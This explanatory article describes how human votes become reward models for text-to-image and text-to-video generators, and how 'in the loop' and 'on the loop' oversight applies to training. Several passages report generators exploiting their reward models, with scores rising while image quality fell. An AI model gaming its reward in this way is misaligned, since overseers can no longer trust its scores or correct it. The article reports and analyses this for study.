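# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop reward models for image and video generators

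## Text-to-image and text-to-video generators, and how human preference enters their training

A text-to-image generator is a machine-learning model that produces a picture to match a written description, called the prompt. A text-to-video generator produces a short clip instead. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large collection of captioned images or videos, much of it from the web. Then, in post-training, they adjust the model so that its outputs come closer to what people like and ask for. Most of the human judgement enters during post-training.

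People can judge the samples used for every update to the generator, or they can judge a set of images in advance and train a second network to predict their verdicts. That network then scores the generator's samples while people supervise. The first arrangement is roughly what "human-in-the-loop" means, because training stops without a person. The second is roughly "human-on-the-loop", because training runs by itself but a person can halt or correct it. Papers on image generation seldom use either label.

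"Vision-language generation" here means producing images or video from text. Captioning is the opposite task, in which a model writes text about an image. Models that can caption are still relevant because developers use them to judge generated images.

### How noise becomes an image

Most current generators are diffusion models or the closely related flow-matching models. To train a diffusion model, a developer adds random noise to a real image and has the network predict how to remove the noise, given the caption and the amount of noise. Training repeats this with many images, at noise levels from light grain to pure static. To generate an image, the program starts with pure random noise, uses the network to predict the noise to remove, removes a little of it, and repeats until a clean picture remains.

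Flow matching draws a straight line between a training image and a sample of noise, and the network learns which way to move along it. To generate an image, a solver follows those directions from noise to image. Recent image and video models have increasingly adopted flow matching because it trains faster and converges more stably, according to *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026). The number of solver steps varies. Xu, Gao and colleagues used 40 for the samples on which they post-trained Alibaba's image generator Qwen-Image-2.0 (*Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, 2026). The early steps, when the noise is strongest, determine the image's layout and main content.

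A text encoder converts the prompt into an array of numbers, which the denoising network takes as input at every step. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a typical design, which combines a text encoder and a denoising network with an autoencoder that compresses images into much smaller arrays and expands them again. The network works on the small array, which saves a great deal of computation, and the autoencoder then turns the result into pixels. Changing the starting noise produces a different picture from the same prompt, so developers can generate as many candidates for one prompt as they are willing to pay for.

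A video generator processes the whole clip as one block. In *Seedance 1.0* (ByteDance Seed, 2025), an autoencoder shrinks the clip fourfold in time and sixteenfold in both height and width, and the network then denoises all the compressed frames together. Some of the network's layers relate the parts of a single frame to one another, and others work across frames, which helps keep a face or a wall consistent over time. *Video Generation Models*, a survey by Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), treats this design as the dominant one but notes that compression over time makes fine details of motion harder to access when developers later try to correct them. Generation is also slow. Even after its engineers made it ten times faster, Seedance 1.0 needed about 41 seconds on an NVIDIA L20 processor to generate five seconds of 1080p video.

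### Why pretraining does not produce what people prefer

Pretraining teaches the network to match its data, using an objective that approximates likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the training images. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) argues that most uses of a generator have little to do with likelihood, because users care whether the image looks good or serves its purpose. It also cites earlier work in which optimising likelihood more strictly often made images worse. If that is right, more pretraining of the same kind will not by itself produce the images users want.

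Cleaning the data helps up to a point. For *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026), a model that both interprets and generates images, developers collected over 200 million web images with their original text and kept 140 million after removing small, heavily compressed and low-scoring ones. A second model then wrote new captions that kept useful details from the original text, such as the breed of a dog. Some taste enters at this stage, since one of the filters used an aesthetic score. But the training objective is unchanged, so the network learns to match all the remaining images, both good and mediocre. Li and colleagues say that pretrained video models tend to reproduce the average web clip, including its motion blur and careless framing. Such models also tend to generate scenes with little movement, because less motion leaves less room for visible error.

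Another difficulty is that prompts give little control over anything that captions leave out. Black and colleagues give the example of file size. Captions rarely mention it, so a user cannot rely on a prompt to get an image that compresses well. The same is probably true of much of what people like in a picture, since few captions on the web mention that the light is convincing or that each hand has five fingers.

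Developers try to improve a pretrained generator by training it on excellent examples. This supervised fine-tuning usually comes before any use of preferences. In *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation*, Xue, Fu and colleagues (2026) use it to remove the most severe and frequent failures, but do not expect it to settle questions of subjective quality. Good examples are not enough for that because they show the network what to imitate, but not which of its own outputs people dislike.

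### Preference pairs, reward models and vision-language models

Projects usually record human judgments as preference pairs, each consisting of two outputs for the same prompt and a note of which one a person preferred. Some also ask people to score each image on a fixed scale.

A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number meant to predict how a person would judge the output. Training adjusts the network until the outputs that people preferred tend to get higher scores. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first output. Because the network learns from these votes, it is weak at judging qualities that the votes capture poorly. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found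 that pairwise votes capture general visual appeal well but are a poor guide to whether an image contains every object the prompt asked for.

Developers can use a reward model without changing the generator, by generating several images for a prompt, scoring them, and showing the user only the best. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) distinguishes this use from post-training, which uses the scores to update the generator's weights so that high-scoring images become more likely, with some constraint that keeps the generator close to its original version.

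A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text, such as a description of the image or an answer to a question about it. These models are now used at almost every stage of building a generator. Qwen-Image-2.0 uses one as its text encoder, and LLaDA2.0-Uni used one to write its captions. Ban and colleagues turned another into a reward model by adding one small layer that outputs a score.

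A vision-language model can also score images without a person looking at them and without being trained on preferences. *Lens* (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model, each generated image with a written list of criteria, and used the model's output as the reward. Black and colleagues tried a simpler version in 2023, in which one model described the generated image in words and the reward was the similarity between that description and the prompt.

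### One prompt, from pretraining to release

The usual sequence is to pretrain the generator, collect judgements, fit a reward model, update the generator, evaluate it and release it. One of the prompts that Xu and colleagues print describes an ancient stone lighthouse on a rocky coast at dawn, its beacon faint through the mist. Suppose this prompt went through every stage of a process like theirs.

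Before anyone types a prompt, people have already decided which training images to collect and set the filter thresholds, though nobody looks at most of the images. The Qwen Team uses automatic filters to remove corrupt files, duplicates and images that match their text poorly, and at higher resolutions also screens for aesthetic quality.

People then judge the pictures. Several models draw the lighthouse, and annotators score each picture from one to five for quality, which covers lighting, colour and texture, and for fidelity, which covers sound structure and the absence of artefacts. In a separate exercise, they choose between two pictures shown side by side. Xu and colleagues gave them a strict order of priorities for this choice: agreement between image and text, then distortion, then texture, then beauty. Whoever set this order influenced every later choice. For example, a beautiful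 lighthouse at noon should lose to a plainer one at dawn if the prompt asked for dawn.

Other projects organise this stage differently. In *Z-Reward* (2026), annotators score the candidates, then refine the scores by comparing candidates for the same prompt. The results go through a quality check, and only annotators whose audited accuracy clears a threshold contribute to the training set. Ban and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Arena, did not need to hire annotators. Arena's website lets the public vote between images from competing models, and they used about 5 million of these votes after filtering out careless voters and poor prompts.

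Fitting the reward model is a computation, but people decide what it should measure. Xu and colleagues built separate models for agreement with the prompt, aesthetics and portraits, and weighted them differently for different categories of prompt. Before training, they also had the untrained generator draw several pictures from each prompt, and dropped any prompt whose pictures scored nearly the same, because such pictures provide almost no information for training.

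The generator then draws a group of lighthouses, each from different noise. The program sends them to the reward models, which run on remote servers, and compares each score with the group's average. It adjusts the generator's weights to make pictures like the higher-scoring ones more likely and pictures like the lower-scoring ones less likely. The cycle repeats with new prompts and pictures. DDPO, a method by Black and colleagues, established this alternation of sampling and updating for diffusion models by treating each denoising step as an action.

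No person contributes to any single update in this scheme. A person could score the lighthouses in place of the reward model, as in some methods, but training would then have to pause for the scores. In the Qwen project, people compared runs and changed the procedure. When Xu and colleagues applied the training signal to all 40 denoising steps, the generator learned to exploit the reward models and its images deteriorated within a few iterations, so they restricted the signal to a subset, mostly the noisiest steps. In another trial, the scores rose steadily even though the generator could no longer render particular styles well or reproduce the faces of celebrities. This work is close to what "on the loop" describes, though Xu and colleagues do not call it that.

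People also judge generators at the evaluation stage. Xu and colleagues entered their generator in an online arena where users vote between two anonymous images. Its Elo rating, which is calculated from wins and losses as in chess, rose from 1115 to 1193. On the usual Elo scale, a 78-point lead means that voters would choose the new version's image over the old one's in about 61 of 100 comparisons.

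Ban and colleagues report a similar gain of 69 points for FLUX.2-dev, an open generator from Black Forest Labs. Their other test case, Ideogram-4, gained only 20 points, with a stated uncertainty of 13 on the new score. Arena's voters supplied the data for the reward model and also judged the final results, so the result is good evidence about their taste but weaker evidence about anyone else's.

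After release, the Qwen Team collect failures from their own tests and from users, and software sorts them by likely cause. Some failures lead to changes in the reward, some to new pretraining data, and some to a better program for rewriting prompts. User complaints about lighthouses with two beacons, for example, can shape the next version. The only manual step the team list in this cycle is reviewing and filtering the new pretraining data.

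### Online and offline feedback

Feedback is offline when people or models judged the images beforehand, and online when they judge samples from the generator being trained. Ban and colleagues used offline votes, which Arena collected between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 models. Some methods, such as Diffusion-DPO, use only offline feedback. Diffusion-DPO trains a generator directly on stored preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

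Researchers call reinforcement learning "online" when it uses newly generated samples, regardless of who or what scores them, so the term can mislead readers about how much people are involved. Xu and colleagues and Ban and colleagues both score new images with a reward model trained on human judgements collected earlier.

How well the reward model predicts human preferences depends on how far the new images have moved from the ones that people saw. After enough training updates, the generator produces images unlike any in the voting data. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev against their own reward model, which was built on five million votes, and separately against the public model PickScore. In both cases the score kept rising while image quality soon levelled off and then fell. New human judgements would at least cover the images that the generator now makes, and a developer can collect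 them for every batch or only when refitting the reward model.

Xue and colleagues take an intermediate approach. They continue to train their reward model on unlabelled outputs from different stages of reinforcement learning, so that it learns from newer material without anyone having to rate it. The temptation to use fewer human raters is greater for video, where each sample takes a lot of compute to generate and a rater has to watch the clip before judging it.

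## What it means for a person to be in or on a training loop

Once a reward model has taken over the scoring, people can disagree about whether a training run still has a "human in the loop". Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of the phrase, which is decades older than image generators and which engineers, soldiers and machine-learning researchers have used in different ways.

### Where the terms come from

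In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) finds the phrase in a review of artificial intelligence that M. J. Pedelty completed for NASA in 1965. Pedelty roughly divided control systems into closed loops that ran without a human and systems that included a human.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorts robotic weapons into three categories by human involvement. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and uses force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop does both by itself, while an operator watches and can override it. A weapon with a human out of the loop does both without any human input. Human Rights Watch wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and it counted some on-the-loop weapons among them because supervision can be so limited that the weapon is in effect out of the loop.

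The main reason to put people on the loop is speed. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who headed the North American air defence command in 2020. O'Shaughnessy told a Senate committee that the military had to move from "human in the loop" to "human on the loop" to act fast enough, while leaving certain decisions to people on ethical grounds. Developers of image generators hand scoring to a reward model for a similar reason.

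*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) compares this military usage, in which a person authorises an action, with two others. In aviation, the person in the loop is there to prevent unintended harm. In machine learning, the person's interactions can be used for further training. An annotator who labels pictures is therefore "in the loop" in the machine-learning sense even if she has no power to stop anything.

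### Gates and switches

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) try to clear up the confusion by defining the terms through cause and effect. They point out that computer scientists use "in the loop" for both an annotator whom a learning system repeatedly queries for labels and a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. The learning system needs the annotator's answers, but the hiring system can run without the manager.

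Baum and Laux define a person as in the loop of a process if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces an output by default, meaning when nobody outside it intervenes, but could also run with the person stepping in to prevent, modify or override the output or the process itself. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

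Baum and Laux illustrate the difference with an older scale of automation levels. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto it. They argue that this changes the kind of role the human has, although on the scale it is only one more step towards automation. For example, if the supervisor of a training run falls asleep, training stops when every new set of weights needs her approval, but continues when she only has a minute to object to each set.

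It follows that a person who must approve every output is in the loop even if she approves them all without looking, and that a person on the loop who watches attentively but never intervenes makes no causal difference to any particular output. Baum and Laux accept this, but they think her watching still serves a purpose, since she would have prevented a bad output if there had been one.

They distinguish three ways of being on the loop, according to when the person acts:

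- Synchronous: the person monitors the system as it works and can intervene at once.
- Asynchronous: the person reviews logs or results afterwards, and any correction affects what the system does next.
- Anticipatory: the person sets limits before the system operates, and can inspect its behaviour and revise them.

Baum and Laux wrote about systems in operation and deliberately set aside the design choices of the company that builds a system. Much of training consists of such choices, so applying their definitions to training extends them beyond their original purpose. The extension looks reasonable because the definitions refer only to a person, a process and its output, without specifying the type of output. A training run has a default course and produces new weights as its output. The timing of the three modes must be adapted, and the obvious substitute for the period of operation is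 the duration of the training run.

An engineer who stops a training run as soon as its sample images get worse is synchronous. One who looks at the images the next morning and changes the reward for later updates is asynchronous. One who limits how far the generator may move from its original version, and revisits that limit as results come in, is anticipatory.

Mistakes in training are easier to reverse than those in most of the cases that Baum and Laux discuss. Their asynchronous reviewer comes too late to change the decision under review, whereas an engineer can often undo a bad update if the program has saved earlier copies of the weights. Whether her review is late also depends on what she is reviewing. If she reviews a bad update the next morning, she is too late to stop later updates from building on it, but she is still early for the release, when the public would first see its effects.

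### Naming the process

DiNapoli uses adaptive cruise control to show that the same driver in the same car can be in the loop or on it, depending on which process the loop covers. If the process is driving the car, which includes steering and deciding when to switch on the cruise control, the driver is in the loop. If the process is only keeping a suitable speed and distance, the driver who monitors it is on the loop.

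DiNapoli concludes that the US Department of Defense should stop using the loop to evaluate AI. Baum and Laux, who have a similar example, conclude more mildly that the terms still work if one says which process they apply to. In their self-driving car, the driver is in the loop for lane changes because she must confirm each one. She is synchronously on the loop for routes because she can override a change of route. For emergency braking, she is on the loop only in the anticipatory sense, since she cannot react in time but may be able to adjust the sensitivity beforehand.

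Their answer suits the training of generators because the stages are easy to tell apart by what each produces: a set of labels, a reward model, new weights, or a released product. DiNapoli's objection still applies to any developer who claims to have a human in the loop without saying at which stage.

For a project organised like the Qwen team's, the definitions apply roughly as follows. The entries for release assume that the developer requires someone's approval, though developers don't have to require it.

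| Process | In the loop | On the loop | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting labels | The annotators or voters, as a group | Staff who can discard labels or change the instructions | Engineers who only use the finished labels |
| Fitting the reward model | Nobody, once the program is running | An engineer who can stop the fitting or repeat it with other data | The annotators, whose labels are already in a file |
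| Updating the generator | Nobody, if a reward model scores the samples; the raters, if people score every batch | An engineer who can halt the run or change the reward | The annotators whose labels trained the reward model |
| Releasing the generator | Whoever must approve the release | Anyone else who can block or withdraw it | Testers whose results are only advice |

The engineer who launches each of these programs would be in the loop if the launch were part of the process, so the entries count each process from just after the launch. The third row covers methods such as D3PO and HERO, in which people judge samples during training, as well as the more common runs that score samples automatically.

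The words "as a group" in the first row are needed because losing any one voter would hardly have changed Arena's reward model. Baum and Laux define the terms for an individual, and by their definition no single Arena voter was in the loop, even while voting. The voters as a group were in the loop, since there would have been no votes without them. A lone annotator who labels everything for a small project meets the definition individually.

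Other definitions would classify some people differently. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) count anyone involved in a single, particular decision made together with an algorithm as in the loop. They acknowledge that this includes some people whom others would place on the loop, and the engineer who halts a run could be one of them. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) sorts arrangements by how much the person does, from trivial monitoring through a single action at the end to involved interaction, and calls them all "in the loop". Both usages are coherent, but the example of the sleeping supervisor shows that they don't capture whether training would continue without the person.

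### Hard cases

Suppose a developer fits a reward model to human votes, freezes it, and trains a generator against it for weeks. The voters are not in the loop, because no update waits for their input, and they are not on the loop, because they cannot change anything during training. Their votes do shape every update in advance, so the anticipatory mode might describe their role.

Baum and Laux rule this out. They say that every design choice constrains what a system does later, so anticipatory control must be distinguished from ordinary design. Their main requirement is that the person can inspect the system's behaviour and revise the constraint. They call a choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life "design, not corrective involvement". By this test, the voters helped design the reward. The developer's engineers may still be on the loop if they look at the generator's images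 and could refit the reward model. Only people in their position could have acted when Arena's FLUX.2-dev runs began to produce worse images with higher scores.

Someone who writes a rubric (a list of criteria, like the one behind the *Lens* reward) before training and never revises it is on the loop only if she could have revised it during training. An author who checks a sample of images every week and leaves the list alone because it still works is on the loop in the anticipatory sense. If she instead hands over the list and moves to another company, she is a designer, even though the list and the resulting generator may be identical.

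Rubrics are easier to revise than reward models. An author can add a line such as "the beacon is lit" in a minute, whereas changing what a reward model rewards usually means getting new labels and refitting the model. A developer who says that people could always refit the model should therefore be able to say who would do it and how soon.

A third person watches the sample images all day but cannot stop the run. However well she understands the images, she is outside the loop, because training does not need her and she cannot change its course. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) draw the same conclusion about what they call a mere observer, who can only watch a risk turn into harm, and about people with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or the chance to make reports that nobody considers.

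A watcher who has no stop button but can telephone an engineer who has one is on the loop if he acts on her calls, because she can change the run through him. If he routinely ignores her, she is not on the loop, even though an organisation chart might show the same reporting line in both cases.

The difference also seems to matter to the people involved. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. People who can watch but not act may also come to feel they have less to report.

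### Whether human labels keep people in the loop

It is tempting to say that any reward model trained on human labels keeps people in the loop, since the scores come from human judgement in the end. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is in the loop of a process if the process cannot produce its output without that person's contribution.
2. The program cannot update the generator without scores from the reward model.
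3. The reward model cannot produce these scores unless people have supplied labels to train it.
4. So the program cannot update the generator unless people have supplied labels.
5. So the people who supplied the labels are in the loop of every update.

Steps 2 and 3 are true of any run that relies on such a model, and step 4 follows from them. We can set aside whether "people" means individuals or a group. The difficulty is inferring step 5 from step 4, and it comes from the word "process" in step 1.

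If the process begins with the first vote and ends with the updated generator, voting is part of it, and the conclusion is true. If the process begins when the program draws a batch of images and ends when it changes the weights, the voting was over before the process began, and the program can repeat the process ten thousand times without anyone contributing. Baum and Laux describe the contribution of a person in the loop as an event in the causal chain, at a point where the system pauses or otherwise requires human input, but an update does not pause for votes that people have already cast.

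The reward model could not exist without the votes, however early they were cast. But if that puts the voters in the loop, it also puts in the photographers whose pictures went into pretraining and the engineers who wrote the training code. DiNapoli quotes the lawyer James Baker, who argues that "a human is always in the loop in some manner", because a human always writes the initial code and chooses to deploy the machine. On this view, even Human Rights Watch's out-of-the-loop weapons have a human in the loop, so the term would apply to every possible system and could not be used to explain how a particular one works.

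The wider usage has some merit. DiNapoli complains that talk of the loop draws attention to the operator and away from the people who designed and tested the system. In 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew, but federal investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) responds to this kind of concern by extending the loop to requirements, design, development and governance. Applied to image generators, this would rightly direct attention to whoever wrote the annotators' instructions.

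The voters were in the loop when Arena collected their votes. Their preferences influence every update that uses the resulting reward model, but the voters are not in the loop of those updates. A reader who hears that a run has a human in the loop usually wants to know whether anyone is judging the pictures that the generator makes now, and the voters' earlier role does not establish that.

### What oversight needs besides a position

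According to Baum and Laux, people on the loop also need "the capacities, information, and authority" to make that position effective. They reserve the term "human overseer" for someone systematically prepared to monitor a process, and placed to monitor it and intervene when necessary, so as to reduce its risks substantially.

A rater who scores every batch in a training run is therefore in the loop, but in that role she does not oversee the run. She supplies the scores that the process needs, and it may be nobody's job to ask her whether the run should continue. If she can also stop the run, she has two roles. Baum and Laux think that combining them keeps a person engaged and familiar with the process, but may leave her without the distance from it that an overseer needs.

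Sterz and colleagues divide the requirements slightly differently. An effective overseer needs the power to make a relevant difference, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. A person can meet three of these conditions and still fail, like the watcher without a stop button, who lacks only the power to make a difference.

An engineer who can halt the run but sees only a graph of the reward has the opposite problem. The Qwen trial in which the generator lost styles and celebrity faces would have looked like a success on such a graph. Baum and Laux warn that oversight in general needs judgement at least partly independent of the system being supervised. For a training run, this means the overseer should look at the images, or at some measure that the generator is not being trained to maximise.

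Keeping an overseer attentive is harder than giving them a stop button. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander. Too many requests can be as bad as too few. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, who confirm so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. A developer who made an engineer approve every update would put a person in the loop but could well end up with less oversight than before.

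Even an attentive overseer may not know whether her work has any effect. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor gave feedback on at least five conversations a week, but the project used the feedback to update the assistant only once. The tutors found the work repetitive. A new filter that let them choose which conversations to concentrate on made it more stimulating, but they remained unsure whether their interventions mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface cannot make up for the lack of a closed loop from overseers' interventions back to the system's behaviour. The study is small and concerns text, but people who review batches of images after they are generated do similar work.

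## Turning human comparisons of images into a reward model

The scores a reward model gives a generator's images contain only as much human judgement as the fitting procedure kept from people's votes. Most projects use much the same procedure, based on a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things that people compare two at a time.

### From votes to scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each image a positive number, its strength, and assumes that the chance of a person choosing image A over image B is A's share of their combined strength. If A has a strength of 3 and B has 1, people choose A three times out of four. A neural network's raw output can be negative, so the reward model outputs a score, and the strength is the exponential of that score, which is always positive. If A and B come from the same prompt and have scores a and b, then

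P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by exp(a) gives the second, which is the logistic function of the difference between the scores.

If the reward model gives two pictures of the lighthouse from the earlier example scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8. The predicted chance that a person chooses the first picture is then 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 69%. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. It is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, if the person chose the first picture, and −ln 0.31, or 1.17, if they chose the second. Training changes the network's weights to reduce the average loss over all the votes.

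A vote changes the scores more when the model gave it a lower probability. If the model gives the first picture a 0.69 probability of being chosen, a vote for it pushes the two scores apart in proportion to 0.31, while a vote for the second pushes them together in proportion to 0.69. When many people judge the same pair, these pushes cancel once the predicted probability equals the share of people who chose the first picture. If seven in ten chose it, the scores then differ by ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

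Adding 5 to both scores would change neither the probability nor the loss, so the votes determine only the differences between the scores of images for the same prompt. A lighthouse with a score of 1.2 is therefore not necessarily a better picture than a portrait with a score of 0.9. Training methods avoid this problem if they compare each image's score with the average for its own prompt.

The model also assumes that a single scale can order all the images. If people choose A over B 69% of the time, and B over C 69% of the time, the two score differences add up to 1.6, so the model predicts that they choose A over C 83% of the time. It cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, although people could produce one if they notice different things in each comparison.

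### What a score leaves out

A vote records which picture a person chose, but not how much better they thought it was. The gap between two scores therefore reflects how consistently people choose one picture, not how strongly they prefer it. Suppose nine in ten people notice a slightly crooked horizon and choose the other picture, though none of them cares much. The fitted gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. If six in ten people love one picture and find the other ugly, while the rest mildly prefer the second, the gap is only about 0.4.

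The score also leaves out people's reasons. For *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025), Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson asked more than 40 AI researchers to compare pairs of images overall and on aesthetics, artefacts, anatomy, composition, style, and whether the requested objects were there. The overall verdict correlated strongly with every attribute except the presence of the requested objects, which fits the observation by Ban and colleagues that votes are a poor guide to missing objects. College students gave similar ratings on a subset of the pairs, which suggests that the results don't just reflect the taste of AI researchers. The specialised reward models that Parthasarathy and colleagues tested could output only an overall score, so a developer who sees a low score cannot tell whether the lighthouse image has an ugly sky or a missing beacon.

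The usual reward model also loses disagreement between people, because it takes only the prompt and the image as input and so gives everyone the same score. If half the voters like saturated colours and half dislike them, the fitted gap between a vivid picture and a muted one is zero, just as it would be for two pictures that nobody could tell apart. The raw data sometimes contain enough information to separate the two cases. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected votes through a public web app that gave each user an anonymous identifier. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used these identifiers to fit a personal reward for each of the 631 users with the most votes, and tested each reward on 50 held-out votes from the same user.

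### ImageReward

Before developers had reward models for generated images, they often scored images with CLIP or an aesthetic predictor. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, scores how similar an image is to a text. The aesthetic predictor, from the open-data organisation LAION, learned from people's ratings of pictures and ignores the prompt. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) replaced both with ImageReward, which they describe as the first general-purpose reward model for text-to-image generation.

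ImageReward took its prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of 1.8 million prompts that people had typed into an image generator. To avoid thousands of near-copies, a language model turned each prompt into a list of numbers, and a program used these to link each prompt to its 150 nearest neighbours. The program then selected prompts one at a time, favouring those with the most unselected neighbours. This produced 10,000 varied prompts, each with four to nine images.

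The annotators worked for a professional labelling company and had to pass a test of how often they agreed with the researchers and with one another. For each prompt, they noted its category and any problems, such as an unclear request. They then rated every image from one to seven for overall quality, agreement with the prompt, and fidelity, meaning freedom from errors such as a unicorn with two horns. Finally, they ranked the images by dragging them into five slots, with at most two images in a slot. The software rejected any ranking that contradicted the ratings. After two months, Xu, Liu and colleagues had valid rankings for 8,878 prompts, and they split these rankings into 136,892 pairs of images.

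The instructions also covered pairs in which one image was better in some respects and worse in others. Annotators were usually to put fidelity and harmlessness above agreement with the prompt, unless one image matched the text clearly better and was only slightly worse otherwise. The Qwen project put agreement with the prompt first. Suppose the prompt asks for a lighthouse at dawn, and one picture shows a perfect lighthouse at noon while the other shows a badly distorted lighthouse at dawn. ImageReward's annotators should choose the first, and Qwen's the second. Both choices would count as "human preference", but they would train the two reward models to rank the same pair in opposite orders.

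ImageReward uses BLIP as its backbone, the pretrained network that developers adapt into a reward model. CLIP processes the image and the text separately and compares the results at the end. Xu, Liu and colleagues used the part of BLIP that combines them earlier, so the network can relate words to parts of the picture. A small added network turns the combined features into a score. BLIP reached 63.1% accuracy with 1,000 training prompts, while CLIP needed 8,000 to reach 63.0%. The network overfitted quickly, so they froze 70% of its layers and trained the rest.

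In separate judgements of 778 pairs, two annotators chose the same image 65.3% of the time, and two researchers did so 71.2% of the time. Random choice would give 50%. On a test set of 6,399 pairs, ImageReward's choice matched the annotator's 65.1% of the time, compared with 54.8% for CLIP and 57.4% for the aesthetic predictor.

ImageReward probably had room to improve, even though it matched an annotator about as often as another annotator would. A second annotator is a noisy predictor of the first. Suppose that, for every pair, a share q of annotators would choose the more popular image. Two random annotators then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², and an agreement rate of 65.3% implies a q of about 0.78. A perfect predictor of the more popular image would therefore match an annotator about 78% of the time. If q varies between pairs, the figure is somewhat lower. The estimate is rough,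 partly because the test prompts came from annotators who agreed unusually well with the researchers.

Part of the trouble was that only one annotator ranked the images for each prompt, with an inspector checking the work. Xu, Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest using several annotators. They also found that going from 1,000 to 8,000 training prompts raised accuracy by only about two percentage points.

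### PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3

Kirstain and colleagues objected to paid annotators for another reason. A prompt may express its writer's idea badly, and a stranger can only guess at the idea. So they let users of their web app judge images generated from prompts the users had written. The app showed two images, replaced the rejected one with a new image, and repeated this until the user changed the prompt. Users could also declare a tie.

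PickScore, the reward model trained on these votes, uses a large version of CLIP. Its loss is defined using KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For a tie, the target probability is 50% for each image, which pushes their scores together. When there is a clear winner, the loss reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss, as Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) show in *HPSv3*.

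On 500 held-out pairs, PickScore predicted the user's choice 70.5% of the time. Human experts scored 68.0% and random guessing 56.8%, which is above 50% because the measure gives partial credit when ties are involved. Kirstain and colleagues call this "superhuman performance", but their experts were friends and coworkers who did not know what the users had in mind, and a gap of 2.5 points on 500 pairs could be chance. The experts' poor performance is the more useful result, since it supports the view that outsiders often misjudge what a user wanted.

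Volunteers are harder to control than employees. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, found that less than 5% of the distinct prompts in Pick-a-Pic, each appearing more than 50 times, accounted for 35% of the examples. PickScore's training compensates by giving repeated prompts less weight. The second version of Pick-a-Pic is larger, with 851,293 pairs and 58,960 prompts according to *FestDPO* (2026).

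For their own reward model, HPSv2, Wu and colleagues hired 50 labellers and seven people to check the labels. The prompts came from photo captions and from DiffusionDB, where 15% of prompts named the artist Greg Rutkowski and 28.5% mentioned the website ArtStation. These style words suit only generators whose training data contained them, and they sometimes contradict one another. Wu and colleagues therefore used ChatGPT to rewrite the prompts as plain sentences, which made them easier to judge, though presumably less like what users type.

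Ten labellers judged every pair in the test set. They agreed 93% of the time when one image came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65% of the time when the images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. The same people with the same instructions can therefore look reliable or unreliable depending on which generators the researchers compare.

Ma and colleagues changed both the images and the labelling for HPSv3. They added images from newer generators and nearly 58,000 high-quality photographs, because earlier datasets contained few examples of very good images. Nine to 19 people judged each new pair, and only pairs on which they overwhelmingly agreed went into the training set. The training set also includes votes from Midjourney users and selections from the three earlier datasets.

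Filtering by agreement removes careless votes, but it also removes pairs on which careful people differ. If nearly everyone agrees on every remaining pair, the reward model trains on few 60–40 splits and may learn to predict large gaps where people are divided. Ma and colleagues address uncertainty by having the network output an average score and a spread instead of a single number. The probability of a preference then depends on both images' spreads, although the spread cannot show who disagrees or why. The method raised accuracy by 2.2 points on the Pick-a-Pic test and by less than one point on the other three.

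| Reward model | Who compared the images | Training pairs | Backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (2023) | Annotators from a labelling company | Most of 136,892 | BLIP |
| PickScore (2023) | Users judging images from their own prompts | 583,747 | CLIP-H |
| HPSv2 (2023) | Hired labellers | 645,090 | CLIP |
| HPSv3 (2025) | Hired annotators and Midjourney users, plus earlier datasets | About 1.5 million | Qwen2-VL-7B |
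| Arena (2026) | Members of the public | About 5 million | Qwen3.6-27B |

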